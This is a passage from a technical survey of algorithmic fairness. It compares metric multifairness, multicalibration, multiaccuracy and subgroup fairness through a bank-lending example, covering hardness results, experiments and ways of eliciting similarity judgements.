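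Their algorithm looks for a disjunction, a rule that accepts an example if at least one of certain features is present. (A conjunction is the negation of a disjunction, so the two problems are equivalent.) For examples with at most r features present, a polynomial of degree about √r can approximate any disjunction, and fitting it takes about n^(√r) time. Among the remaining examples, the algorithm guesses one that the best rule rejects. None of the features present in that example can belong to the rule, so each correct guess eliminates more than r features, and at most n/r such guesses are needed. If the best rule accepts nearly all of these examples, the algorithm accepts them too. Setting r to n^(2/3) balances the time spent on fitting and guessing. In September 2026, *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* still relied on this running time.

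Halfspaces are worse, because with no assumption about how the features are distributed, even doing slightly better than guessing is intractable, according to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026). Assuming a Gaussian distribution helps only when low accuracy is enough. Tiegel (2022) showed in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that for an accuracy of ε the running time must grow roughly as n to the power 1/ε², if certain geometric problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) reached a similar limit from a related assumption in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*. The bank needs an accuracy of 0.005, which makes the exponent roughly 40,000.

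Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, studied the closely related problem of finding subgroups whose approval rate differs from everyone else's. They compared groups using statistical parity rather than comparing pairs of people using a metric. For Gaussian features, they gave an algorithm that finds such subgroups among halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. Each of these halfspaces contains exactly half the population, so none isolates a small minority. For halfspaces in general, they proved under a cryptographic assumption that no fast algorithm can even tell whether an unfair subgroup exists.

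### When the search misses a violation

A bank could still use a heuristic, a method that often works but has no guarantee. Kearns and colleagues used one for subgroup fairness. If a heuristic reports a violated set, the panel can check it with fresh judgements, so the bank need not act on a false alarm. A missed violation is more dangerous because the bank would not know about it.

Suppose the heuristic never finds the set "qualified P with qualified Q". The bank then finds no violation, saves the current scoring rule, and takes a step to reduce the loss. The average of the saved rules can have a residual of 0.8 on that set while the bank reports a tolerance of 0.1. A low loss doesn't rule this out, since a bank that overlooks a constraint can usually reduce its loss further. Kim and colleagues warned in the March 2018 version that heuristics, and learners designed for one distribution,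 could "certify" unfair predictions in this way.

An auditor can state the search as an optimisation problem and run it on a commercial solver, but the solver's failure to find a violated set doesn't prove fairness. Hsu and colleagues point out that solvers get some of their speed from shortcuts and rounding that can make them miss solutions.

A more promising remedy is testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023. An ordinary learner designed for Gaussian data may return any rule, however bad, when the data are not Gaussian. A testable learner checks the data first and may return no rule. Under the definition in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), any rule it returns must, with high probability, be nearly as good as the best rule in the class, whatever the distribution. It must also usually return a rule when the data have the assumed property.

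No test can establish that an arbitrary distribution is Gaussian. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains that testable learning avoids this problem because the learner only has to verify the properties its own guarantee uses. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms "self-certifying" and describes rapid progress on them since 2023.

Hsu and colleagues present this as a way to certify fairness. If the data pass the test and the search finds no seriously harmed subgroup, the certificate is sound up to the search's accuracy and a small chance of failure. If the same approach were applied to metric multifairness, a bank whose data failed the test would get no certificate, even if its scores were fair. That seems better than a false certificate, but a bank whose files consist mostly of yes-or-no answers should expect to fail any test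 designed for Gaussian features.

### Two populations and a hidden rule

Giving everyone the same score is always fair, and a bank can do it without any judgements or search, so no theorem can show that fairness alone is hard to achieve. Kim and colleagues proved limits on being fair and useful at once, using a construction in which the bank can reduce its loss only by discovering a hidden rule.

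In a simplified version, a third of the applicants are newcomers and the rest are long-standing customers. According to the bank's records, customers repay and newcomers default, so without a fairness condition the bank would score every customer 1 and every newcomer −1. A hidden rule selects half the newcomers. The metric puts the selected newcomers at distance 0 from every customer, and the other newcomers at distance 2. For each possible hidden rule, C contains a set that pairs the newcomers that rule selects with all the customers.

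The loss is |f(x) − y|, where y is 1 for someone who repays and −1 for someone who defaults. If the bank gives everyone a score of 1, its scores are fair and its average loss is 2/3. If it knew the hidden rule, it could give 1 to the customers and the selected newcomers, and −1 to the other newcomers. Those scores would satisfy every distance constraint, and the average loss would fall to 1/3.

A bank whose loss is close to 1/3 must have learned the hidden rule. The average distance is 0 on the set that belongs to the rule, so the selected newcomers must score about as high as the customers. Scoring the customers low would raise the loss too much, because there are twice as many customers as newcomers. The remaining newcomers must then score close to −1, or the loss would be too high. With τ = 0.02 and a loss within 0.006 of 1/3, the sign of the score matches the hidden rule for at least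 95% of newcomers. So training a fair and useful classifier is at least as hard as learning the hidden rule with the panel's judgements as examples.

### How many judgements are unavoidable

Suppose each newcomer's file has n yes-or-no features, and the hidden rule selects newcomers who have an odd number of yeses among some secret subset of the features. Such a rule is called a parity function. There are 2ⁿ subsets, so log₂|C| = n.

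Each judgement gives the bank at most one equation about the secret subset. After k independent equations, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ subsets remain possible. Either the equations determine whether the rule selects a given newcomer, or exactly half the remaining subsets select her. With 20 features and 15 equations, the bank knows the answer for one newcomer in 32 and can only guess for the rest. Even with 19 equations, it knows the answer for only half of newcomers.

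This gives Theorem 4. An algorithm that guarantees metric multifairness for every collection and metric needs on the order of log|C| judgements, or else its loss approaches what it could achieve with no judgements at all. (The March version has an extra factor of log log|C|. Uniformly random newcomers do not require it, since on average fewer than two beyond the first n are enough to supply n independent equations.)

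Each set in this construction, except the one for the empty subset, contains a ninth of all ordered pairs, so the difficulty does not come from the sets being small.

For a million sets, the lower bound is about 20 judgements, while the worst-case upper bound in the previous section was 1.75 million. Squaring the number of sets roughly doubles both bounds. But Theorem 4 treats the tolerance and the minimum size as constants, and nearly all of the 1.75 million comes from those two parameters and the constants in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out methods that need far fewer judgements from the panel.

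If the panel's judgements are exact, a computer can find the secret subset quickly by solving the n equations with ordinary elimination. Noise can make some of the equations false. Suppose the selected newcomers are at distance 0.2 from the customers and the others at distance 1.8, and the panel only answers 0 or 2. Its answers can be right on average and still point to the wrong group a tenth of the time, which makes a tenth of the bank's equations false. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) lists the problem of solving such equations, called learning parity with noise, as open. Unless the panel can judge the same pair repeatedly with fresh errors, the bank might have enough judgements to determine the rule and still be unable to compute it.

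### How much computing is unavoidable

The second limit replaces parities with pseudorandom functions. A short secret key determines each of these functions. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no fast algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Such functions exist if one-way functions do, which Rothblum and Yona's hardness result also assumes.

If a pseudorandom function selects the newcomers, a fast algorithm that produced fair scores with a loss near 1/3 would be predicting the function's outputs, which no fast algorithm can do. Proposition 5 therefore states that, if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can be efficient, fair and close to the best loss for every collection C. The obstacle is computing time. A key of 100 bits allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, and a few hundred judgements would normally be enough to single out the right one if the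 bank had time to try them all. Under a stronger assumption about pseudorandom functions, the March version concludes that the running time must grow at least as some fixed power of |C|. In the worst case, a better algorithm than checking the sets one by one can reduce that power but cannot avoid such growth.

The same construction shows that a violation can be easy to check but hard to find. Suppose the bank scores every customer 1 and every newcomer 0. Over all pairs of a newcomer and a customer, the average score gap and the average distance are both 1, so the scores look fair. On the hidden set, the average gap is still 1 but the distance is 0. An auditor without the key cannot find that set, or even tell that C contains a violated set, but an insider who knew the key could name it, and a few hundred judgements would then prove the violation.

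Proposition 5 has little bearing on the collections that a regulator would be likely to choose, since nobody would write a fairness rule in terms of cryptographic functions. Kim and colleagues suggest using conjunctions, but neither their positive nor their negative results settle that case. Theorem 3 needs a fast agnostic learner, and the best one known for long conjunctions is far from polynomial time. The hardness proof only shows that training a fair and useful classifier is at least as hard as learning the hidden rule from clean labels, which is easy for conjunctions. A fast training method for long conjunctions may therefore exist even if fast agnostic learning is impossible, but it could not search for violated sets the way the 2018 algorithm does.

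## Other guarantees for rich families of subgroups, 2018 to 2026

Metric multifairness grew out of multicalibration, an earlier idea that needs no similarity metric. In November 2017, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires predictions to be right on average in every group that a simple program can pick out. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum all worked on that paper and later named it as the inspiration for metric multifairness. Also in November 2017, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) independently proposed subgroup fairness in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. It requires similar acceptance or error rates across such groups. Both conditions use sets of people instead of sets of pairs, and both rely on records that a bank already has instead of a panel's judgements. This is probably one reason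 they have a record of experiments and metric multifairness does not.

### Multicalibration

Let q(x) be the predicted chance that applicant x will repay, and p*(x) the true chance. C is now a collection of sets of people, each with at least a share γ of the population. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every set S in C and every prediction v,

|E_{S,v} p*(x) − v| ≤ α,

where E_{S,v} is the average over the members of S whose prediction is v. The definition ignores up to a share α of each set, because some predictions go to too few people to check. Nobody can observe a true chance, but in a large group the share of people who repay comes close to the average chance.

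Checking each prediction separately reveals errors that cancel out in the average over S. Suppose everyone in S has a 50% chance of repaying. A bank that predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the other half is right on average, but it gives different predictions to people with the same chance of repaying. It fails the condition because only half of the people given a 100% prediction repay.

A rich C also prevents the bank from overlooking good customers whom it could identify from its own files. If half of S will certainly repay and the other half certainly won't, a prediction of 50% for everyone is calibrated on S. It isn't calibrated on the set of repayers, so it fails once C contains that set.

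The learning algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then looks for people in one of the sets who share a prediction that is wrong on average, and corrects it. Suppose the bank predicts 60% for a group of tenants, 80% of whom repay. Raising these predictions by 20 points lowers the group's mean squared distance from the true chances by 0.2² = 0.04, however much the individual chances differ. That distance can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. With α = 0.1, predictions rounded to tenths and sets that each contain at least 5% of the population, about 50,000 corrections are always enough.

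Corrections of this kind improve accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any existing predictor there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true chances exceeds the existing predictor's by less than 6α. At α = 0.1 this bound is 0.6, which is useless because predicting 50% for everyone never gives a mean squared distance above 0.25. At α = 0.01 the bound is a more useful 0.06.

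Multicalibration needs more data than metric multifairness as the tolerance shrinks. The average distances in metric multifairness stay fixed during training, but in multicalibration the group "members of S with prediction v" changes with every correction. Each new estimate therefore depends on earlier ones, and reusing a sample in this way can make the estimates misleading. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add random noise to the estimates, a technique from privacy research, so that one sample can be used throughout. Their bound on the number of labelled examples is proportional to log|C|/(α^5.5·γ^1.5). Halving the tolerance α multiplies this bound by 45, compared with 4 for metric multifairness's bound on similarity judgements.

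The computing time depends on weak agnostic learning, which requires only finding a rule that has some correlation with the labels whenever a good rule exists. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor for C is about as hard as this task, and Kearns and colleagues proved the same for checking subgroup fairness. The 2018 results on metric multifairness include no such equivalence.

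### Multiaccuracy and subgroup fairness

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed a weaker condition that first appeared in the multicalibration paper. If y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults, multiaccuracy requires

E[c(x)·(q(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C,

where each function c gives every person a number from −1 to 1. Suppose C contains the function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, along with its negative. The condition then becomes

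Pr(S)·|average prediction in S − repayment rate in S| ≤ α.

The bank that predicted 100% for half of S and 0% for the rest passes this test, unless some function in C separates the two halves. But an auditor no longer has to divide every set by prediction. Gohar and Cheng describe a hierarchy of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. These conditions multiply the error q(x) − y by a further weight that depends on the prediction. A constant weight gives multiaccuracy, and richer classes of weights approach multicalibration.

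Subgroup fairness has a similar formula, but compares a group with the whole population instead of comparing predictions with outcomes:

Pr(S)·|acceptance rate in S − overall acceptance rate| ≤ α.

Another version compares false positive rates, which here are the shares of defaulters whom the bank approves. It replaces Pr(S) with the share of the population who belong to S and default. (Kearns and colleagues write γ for the tolerance, which is α here.)

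Suppose black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the applicants, and a bank approves only the black men and the white women. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, so the left-hand side is 0 for men, women, black applicants and white applicants. For black women it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. But because the left-hand side is weighted by group size, when α = 0.01 and the overall acceptance rate is 50%, a bank can refuse everyone in a group that makes up 2% of the population.

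Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier as a game between two algorithms. In each round, a "Learner" picks the classifier that best balances errors against unfairness to the groups found so far. An "Auditor" then picks the group treated most unfairly by the mix of all classifiers chosen so far. If both algorithms solve their problems exactly, the mix approaches the most accurate fair one over repeated rounds. The bank draws a classifier at random from this mix.

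| Condition | Sets of | What it compares | Data needed | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric multifairness | Pairs | Average score gap and average distance | Similarity judgements, plus outcomes or an existing model's scores | A linear scoring rule, or new scores for a fixed list of people |
| Multicalibration | People | Predicted and actual outcome rates, at each prediction | Outcomes | Predicted probabilities |
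| Multiaccuracy | People | Average prediction and actual outcome rate | Outcomes and an existing model's predictions | Corrections to that model |
| Subgroup fairness | People | A group's acceptance or false positive rate and the overall rate | Protected attributes and outcomes | A random mix of classifiers |

### Why none of the three main conditions contains another

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, with a somewhat larger tolerance. Kim and colleagues note that metric multifairness does not directly generalise multicalibration or subgroup fairness. Simple examples show that neither implies metric multifairness.

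Giving everyone the same score satisfies subgroup fairness and, under any metric, metric multifairness, but the score isn't calibrated for every group if groups repay at different rates. Predicting each person's true chance of repaying is multicalibrated on every collection of groups. However, it fails metric multifairness if the panel considers people with different chances alike, and it can lead to unequal acceptance rates.

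The other two conditions can give different results, as the earlier example of groups P and Q shows. The individually fair scores gave approval rates of 68% in P and 32% in Q. The overall rate is 50%, so the parity formula gives 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for each group, which exceeds the limit of α = 0.05. Conversely, approving an arbitrary half of every group equalises acceptance rates but fails metric multifairness if all the applicants are equally qualified.

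Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that the true chances define a metric. On a scale from 0 to 2, the distance between two people would be twice the difference between their chances. Scores that follow the true chances would satisfy metric multifairness exactly under this metric, but so would a constant score, so the metric would not reproduce multicalibration.

Repayment records could not replace the panel's estimates of that metric either. Two people who each have a 50% chance of repaying are at distance 0, but half the time one repays and the other defaults. Using outcomes in place of chances would put them at an average distance of 1.

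### When worse terms cause worse repayment

The choice between these conditions matters most when the records reflect past unfairness. Suppose lenders have charged qualified members of Q higher interest than equally qualified members of P. As a result, 70% of the qualified borrowers in Q repay, compared with 90% in P. Since 90% of both groups would repay on equal terms, the panel puts them at distance 0.

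If C contains both sets of qualified borrowers, multicalibration preserves the gap. If the average prediction can be off by up to 5 percentage points in each set, it must still be at least 85% in P and at most 75% in Q. A bank with a break-even point of 82% could then approve every qualified applicant from P and refuse every qualified applicant from Q.

Metric multifairness forbids this if C contains the set that pairs qualified members of P with qualified members of Q. The average distance within these pairs is 0, so with τ = 0.1 the two members' chances of approval can differ by at most 5 percentage points on average. If the bank used its predictions directly as chances of approval, no predictor could satisfy both conditions. Subgroup fairness addresses the problem less precisely because Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes alone. Parity would therefore require equal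 overall acceptance rates for P and Q, whatever their members' qualifications.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that multicalibration does not address unfair data, and call this the most important aspect of fairness it leaves out. They accept that preferential treatment may be justified when, for example, past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness* calls multicalibration a form of "evidence-based fairness". In the lending example, the evidence is loans made on bad terms.

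Sometimes it is right to preserve a gap between groups. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a genetics company that evened out its risk estimates across groups would misinform its customers. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions both among Ashkenazi customers and among others, so the company can't base its estimates on ancestry alone if its data allow finer distinctions.

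A metric can also allow for real differences in risk, but someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. A metric built on repayment records would put the qualified members of P and Q about 0.4 apart, so it would permit the same gap as multicalibration.

### Mixing an accurate metric with a corrective one

Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise. A regulator could design one metric that preserves accuracy and another that corrects for past disadvantage, then require metric multifairness under a combination of the two. For loans, they suggest combining credit scores, which tend to be calibrated, with a metric that treats the top percentiles of every group as similar. With a weight w between 0 and 1, a simple combination is

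d(x, x′) = w·d_acc(x, x′) + (1 − w)·d_cor(x, x′),

where d_acc is the accuracy-preserving metric and d_cor the corrective one.

In the lending example, d_acc is 0.4 between qualified members of P and Q, and d_cor is 0. Ignoring the tolerance, the bank may therefore keep the full gap of 20 percentage points if w = 1, half of it if w = 0.5, and none if w = 0. Changing w takes little extra work, because the average of the mixed distance over any set is the same weighted mix of the averages of d_acc and d_cor. If the bank can compute d_acc from its files, the panel has to judge only d_cor, and its judgements remain valid for every w.

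The weakness of the proposal is that Kim and colleagues call for an "appropriate combination" without specifying what w should be. At w = 0.5, the predictions no longer match repayment rates and equally qualified people still get different treatment, so a regulator would need some reason to prefer this result to either extreme. Setting w = 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since constant scores still pass.

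Averaging can also loosen a comparison that one of the metrics gets right. Suppose a woman from Q and a man from P have the same credit score, which puts her near the top of Q but him only in the middle of P. The distance between them is 0 under the credit metric but might be 1 under a metric based on percentiles. At w = 0.5, the bank may then give them scores that differ by 0.5. Requiring fairness under both metrics separately would prevent this but would limit the bank to the smaller of the two average distances on every set.

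Another option is to correct the decisions and leave the predictions unchanged. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggested applying corrective measures to a multicalibrated predictor, and *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) developed such a method. It adjusts only the rule that turns a trained regression's predictions into decisions. On census data from Pennsylvania, it quickly came close to satisfying fairness constraints for overlapping groups defined by sex and race, even though the regression lacked the calibration that the theory assumes. Someone still has to choose the constraints, but the bank keeps an uncorrected estimate of each applicant's risk.

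### The first experiments

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, studied whether hidden unfairness to subgroups arises when nobody intends it. Their four datasets covered violent crime in 1,994 American communities, the bar exam results of 2,053 law students, the incomes of 2,021 adults and the grades of 396 students. They trained linear classifiers and audited them for unequal false positive rates across every group that a linear rule on 3 to 18 protected features could define.

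Classifiers that were fair with respect to each protected attribute separately were often substantially unfair to some subgroup. Training for subgroup fairness greatly reduced this unfairness, with a mild loss of accuracy. But Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training records, so the results don't show how fair the classifiers would be to new people. They also used linear regression as a heuristic to search for mistreated groups, so the worst violations may have been larger than the ones they found.

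Kim, Ghorbani and Zou tested multiaccuracy on a network that labels faces as male or female. They trained it on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, then corrected it with 855 photographs from a dataset balanced by sex and skin colour. The auditor, a simple regression that looks for patterns in the network's errors, had no information about skin colour. These were the error rates on 415 other people:

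| Group | Original network | After correction | After retraining its last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Among the roughly 89 dark-skinned women in the test, errors fell from about 35 to 11. Retraining worked better, but it requires access to the network's internals, while the correction needs only its outputs.

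The correction made the labels slightly worse for men. On a less balanced set of photographs, the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, while the rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%. The paper's "do-no-harm" theorem is compatible with such increases, since it bounds an audited group's error rate only by three times its original value plus a small allowance.

The auditor's success also depended on how the software encoded the photographs. With features from the second-to-last layer of the original network, the correction reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women only to 17.0%. A network trained mostly to recognise other faces may discard information needed for the audit.

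### When multicalibration post-processing helps

The face classifier had an obvious fault. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) examined how much ordinary models need correction. They ran 40,000 experiments on 8 datasets with 10 models, from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. A typical group was "college graduates over 40". Post-processing used records that were then unavailable for training, so the comparison let the uncorrected models train on those records as well.

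Hansen and colleagues found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated on subgroups too. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that post-processing had only a limited effect on tabular data, and gives this as the reason its own tests also include images and text. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), Hansen and colleagues even got better multicalibration on some tasks from standard methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression, than from holding out data for a special algorithm.

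The corrections help more when the training labels are poor. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports tests of models trained on incomplete or indirect labels, using data that included credit defaults, mortgage applications, photographs and online comments. These models were less well calibrated, so post-processing had more to correct. A lender with plenty of reliable repayment records should therefore expect less benefit than one with only indirect evidence about who repays.

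Some of the difficulty lies in the algorithms, which usually round predictions to a fixed set of values before each correction to check people with the same prediction together. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* identifies this rounding as one obstacle to useful post-processing. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original paper's pseudocode corrects the predictions in a sample but does not produce rules for new people. To score a new applicant, a bank has to save every correction and apply them all in order.

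### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. The method uses standard software for gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

The method adds the model's current prediction to each person's features. A tree can then split on age, country and the prediction to find groups such as adults in one country whose predictions are close to 0.3. Each round of corrections changes the predictions, so the method repeats with the new ones until the loss on held-out data stops falling. The user chooses which features to protect but doesn't have to list any groups. Tax and colleagues consider the need for such lists one of the main reasons companies had made little use of multicalibration.

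In live trials on 27 models, the method beat Platt scaling, which applies a single curve to all predictions, on 24 of them. On another platform at Meta, it improved log loss, a measure of predictive accuracy, for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These results are strong evidence that multicalibration can improve predictions, but weaker evidence about fairness, because they don't include outcomes for any disadvantaged group.

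### Methods for many intersecting groups

Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide a population into about a million subgroups, many of them nearly empty. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) enforce fairness only on subgroups with enough people. They also enforce it on broad groups, such as all women, which could otherwise lose protection when the small subgroups are dropped.

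During training, a single additional model for all the groups tries to infer people's membership from their scores, and the main model learns to make this difficult. Part of the bound on sampling error grows with the number of groups, but only as the square root of a logarithm. With 10,000 records and a fixed minimum group size, going from a thousand groups to a million raises that part by 19%. The method outperformed earlier ones on benchmark data, especially when there were many attributes.

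Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, use an optimisation method that can find the worst-treated group with certainty, apart from the solver's numerical approximations. When the solver finds a promising classifier, the method looks for the group that the classifier treats worst. If the unfairness is too large, the method adds a constraint and solves again. Fewer than ten constraints were often enough, although the number of possible groups was exponential. The paper also proves that the worst group under the parity version of subgroup fairness is the one whose share of the approved applicants differs most from its share of the refused ones.

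Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, penalise a model during training if its decisions reveal information about people's combined protected attributes. They tested the method on census data with three such attributes and on photographs with two, and it reduced unfairness with a modest loss of accuracy. Estimating the penalty reliably requires examples from all the groups in every small batch of training data, which is hard to achieve with their photographs because one group is hundreds of times larger than another.

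### From groups of people to sets of pairs

The findings of the early audits probably apply to metric multifairness too. If classifiers often mistreat some subgroup even when nobody designed them to be unfair, a bank that passes the broad comparison P × Q may well fail a finer one without knowing it.

The search methods will probably carry over too, since finding a violated comparison set is the same kind of learning problem. Boosted trees could take two people's files as input and look for sets of pairs with an excess. A bank might also find that a few constraints are enough, as Němeček and colleagues did, since many comparison sets overlap. But no one has tested this.

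The accuracy gains from multicalibration are unlikely to carry over to metric multifairness. A multicalibration correction moves predictions towards actual repayment rates, while a metric multifairness correction moves scores towards what the panel considers fair. For the borrowers who paid higher interest, the two corrections move scores in opposite directions. The finding that ordinary training is often sufficient for multicalibration does not apply here either. Training on outcomes encourages calibration, but it encourages agreement with the panel only if the panel's distances happen to follow differences in the chance of repayment.

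The experiments also relied on data that banks and researchers can get far more easily than similarity judgements. Every loan eventually provides an outcome at no extra cost, though a refused application never does. The dataset of 2,053 law students includes each student's exam result, but no judgements of how similar the students are. Multicalibration post-processing can take outcomes away from training, which is part of the reason it performed poorly in some of Hansen and colleagues' tests. Metric multifairness has an advantage here, because similarity judgements can't be used to train a model to predict repayment, so a bank loses no training data by using them to enforce fairness.

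## Where the similarity judgements come from, 2018 to 2026

No bank keeps records of how similar its applicants are, so it has to ask somebody. Kim and colleagues assume that a regulator or a panel of experts will give a number for each randomly drawn pair. They assume almost nothing about the metric, which need not even satisfy the triangle inequality (the rule that the distance from Ana to Ben is never more than the distance from Ana to Carla plus the distance from Carla to Ben). The answers can be wrong, as long as they are right on average. If Δ(x, x′) is the panel's answer about x and x′, then

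E[Δ(x, x′)] = d(x, x′).

Other researchers have looked for questions that people can answer more easily, and most of these questions don't ask for a number at all.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random errors cancel out in the averages, but a bias that all the panellists share does not. If the bias adds b to every answer, the bank ends up enforcing

E_S |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ E_S d(x, x′) + b + τ

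on every set in C. With τ = 0.1, a panel that understates all distances by 0.1 removes the tolerance altogether, and the bank loses accuracy to a stricter rule than the regulator intended. If the bias varies from pair to pair, each constraint shifts by the average bias on its set.

The scale can cause bias. Answers run from 0 to 2, so errors about two people at distance 0 can only go upwards. If panellists' impressions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they answer 0 whenever an impression is negative, their average answer for identical people is about 0.08. This overestimate loosens the fairness requirement for equally qualified people, where accuracy matters most for metric multifairness.

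People also find it hard to give numerical distances. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, points out that most people have no practice in producing a consistent set of distances, and that staying consistent may get harder as they answer more questions.

### Easier questions, 2018 to 2020

A regulator may recognise unfair treatment without being able to put a number on similarity. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) built a method on this idea at about the same time as the 2018 proposal. In each round, k applicants arrive and the bank sets each one's chance of getting a loan. The regulator then lists every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, without saying by how much. The bank adjusts its rule before the next round.

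Gillen and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis metric, which is the straight-line distance between two people's files after a fixed reweighting and mixing of the features:

d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖, where A is a matrix.

For example, A could double differences in income and give postcodes no weight. Two people with identical files are always at distance 0, so the metric cannot reflect anything missing from the files, such as an immigrant's payment history abroad.

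With k applicants per round and n features, the bank breaks the rule by more than ε in at most k²n²·log(n/ε) rounds, up to a constant factor, however long it continues. Over T rounds, its total profit falls short of the best fair policy's by roughly √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But with 10 applicants per round and 20 features, k²n² is 40,000, so the guarantee is of little use in a small lender's first years. The rule also compares only people in the same round. Gillen and colleagues chose this so that early mistakes would not constrain the bank later.

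Ilvento still wanted to learn distances, but with very few numerical questions. Her method relies on a human "arbiter" who knows the field, has no explicit biases and never contradicts herself. Most of the questions have the form "Is Ana closer to Ben or to Carla?" The answers are used to sort everyone by distance from a chosen reference person, r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances at a few places in the sorted list, until every distance from r is known to within α. For 8,000 applicants, the sorting takes roughly 100,000 comparisons. The number of numerical answers grows only in proportion to 1/α or the logarithm of the number of applicants, whichever is larger.

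If Ana is 0.5 from r and Ben is 0.2 from r, the triangle inequality puts them at least 0.3 apart, so the method records 0.3. A recorded distance may be far too small, but it exceeds the true one by at most α. Underestimates are safe for both individual fairness and metric multifairness, because lower distances only tighten the constraints, but they can reduce the bank's accuracy. For example, two people who are both 0.3 from r get a recorded distance of 0, although they could be 0.6 apart. Adding more reference people and keeping the largest recorded distance for each pair reduces the problem, especially when most people have many close neighbours.

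Ilvento assumes no formula for the metric, but to cover new applicants she assumes that an algorithm can learn from the files whether somebody is within a given distance of r. She also gives a version for an arbiter who may make bounded errors in the numbers and may call a comparison too close to decide.

Also in 2019, Jung, Kearns and colleagues dropped distances in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. For each pair of people, they ask experts or the people affected to choose one of four answers: the two must get the same treatment, the first must do at least as well as the second, the second must do at least as well as the first, or none of these requirements applies. The answers can therefore express merit, which a distance cannot. They don't have to be consistent with each other or with any metric.

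The bank then looks for the most accurate randomised classifier whose average violation stays below a limit. Each violation is weighted by the share of the panel that asked for the constraint. Suppose half the panel wants Ana to do at least as well as Ben, but the bank gives Ben an 80% chance of approval and Ana 50%. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the 30-point gap is a violation of 20 points, which counts as 10. As in strong metric multifairness, pairs with slack cannot offset this violation. Jung and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes close to the lowest possible error, provided it has a fast method for ordinary classification. They also prove that the average violation on new pairs stays close to the average on the judged pairs if the sample is large enough.

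Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, again used reported violations but dropped the Mahalanobis assumption. In each round, their auditor names one pair that the bank has treated too differently, or reports that there is none. The distances need only be symmetric and non-negative, and may change between rounds. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation and the shortfall in accuracy both grow roughly as √T.

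If applicants arrive at random, the average of all the classifiers used also satisfies approximate metric-fairness, Rothblum and Yona's condition that nearly all pairs are treated fairly. Over T rounds, the additional slack and the share of unfair pairs both shrink in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing them to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds, and reducing them to 0.01 takes 100 million. The auditor has to inspect every round, and each violation affects real applicants before the bank learns of it. By contrast, the panel in metric multifairness can finish before the bank scores anyone.

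| Approach | Question to the judges | Assumption about the metric | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric multifairness (2018) | How far apart are these two people? | Symmetric and non-negative | Average score gaps exceed average distances by at most τ on every set in C |
| Reported violations (2018) | Which pairs did the bank treat too differently? | Mahalanobis | Few rounds with large violations of individual fairness |
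| Human arbiter (2019) | Is A closer to B or to C? Plus a few numerical distances | Triangle inequality | Learned distances at most slightly too large |
| Fairness elicitation (2019) | Should A do at least as well as B? | No metric | Small average violation |
| Auditor without a metric (2020) | Can you name one pair that the bank treated too differently? | Symmetric and non-negative | Few rounds with violations, and fairness for nearly all pairs |

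### Metrics learned from examples

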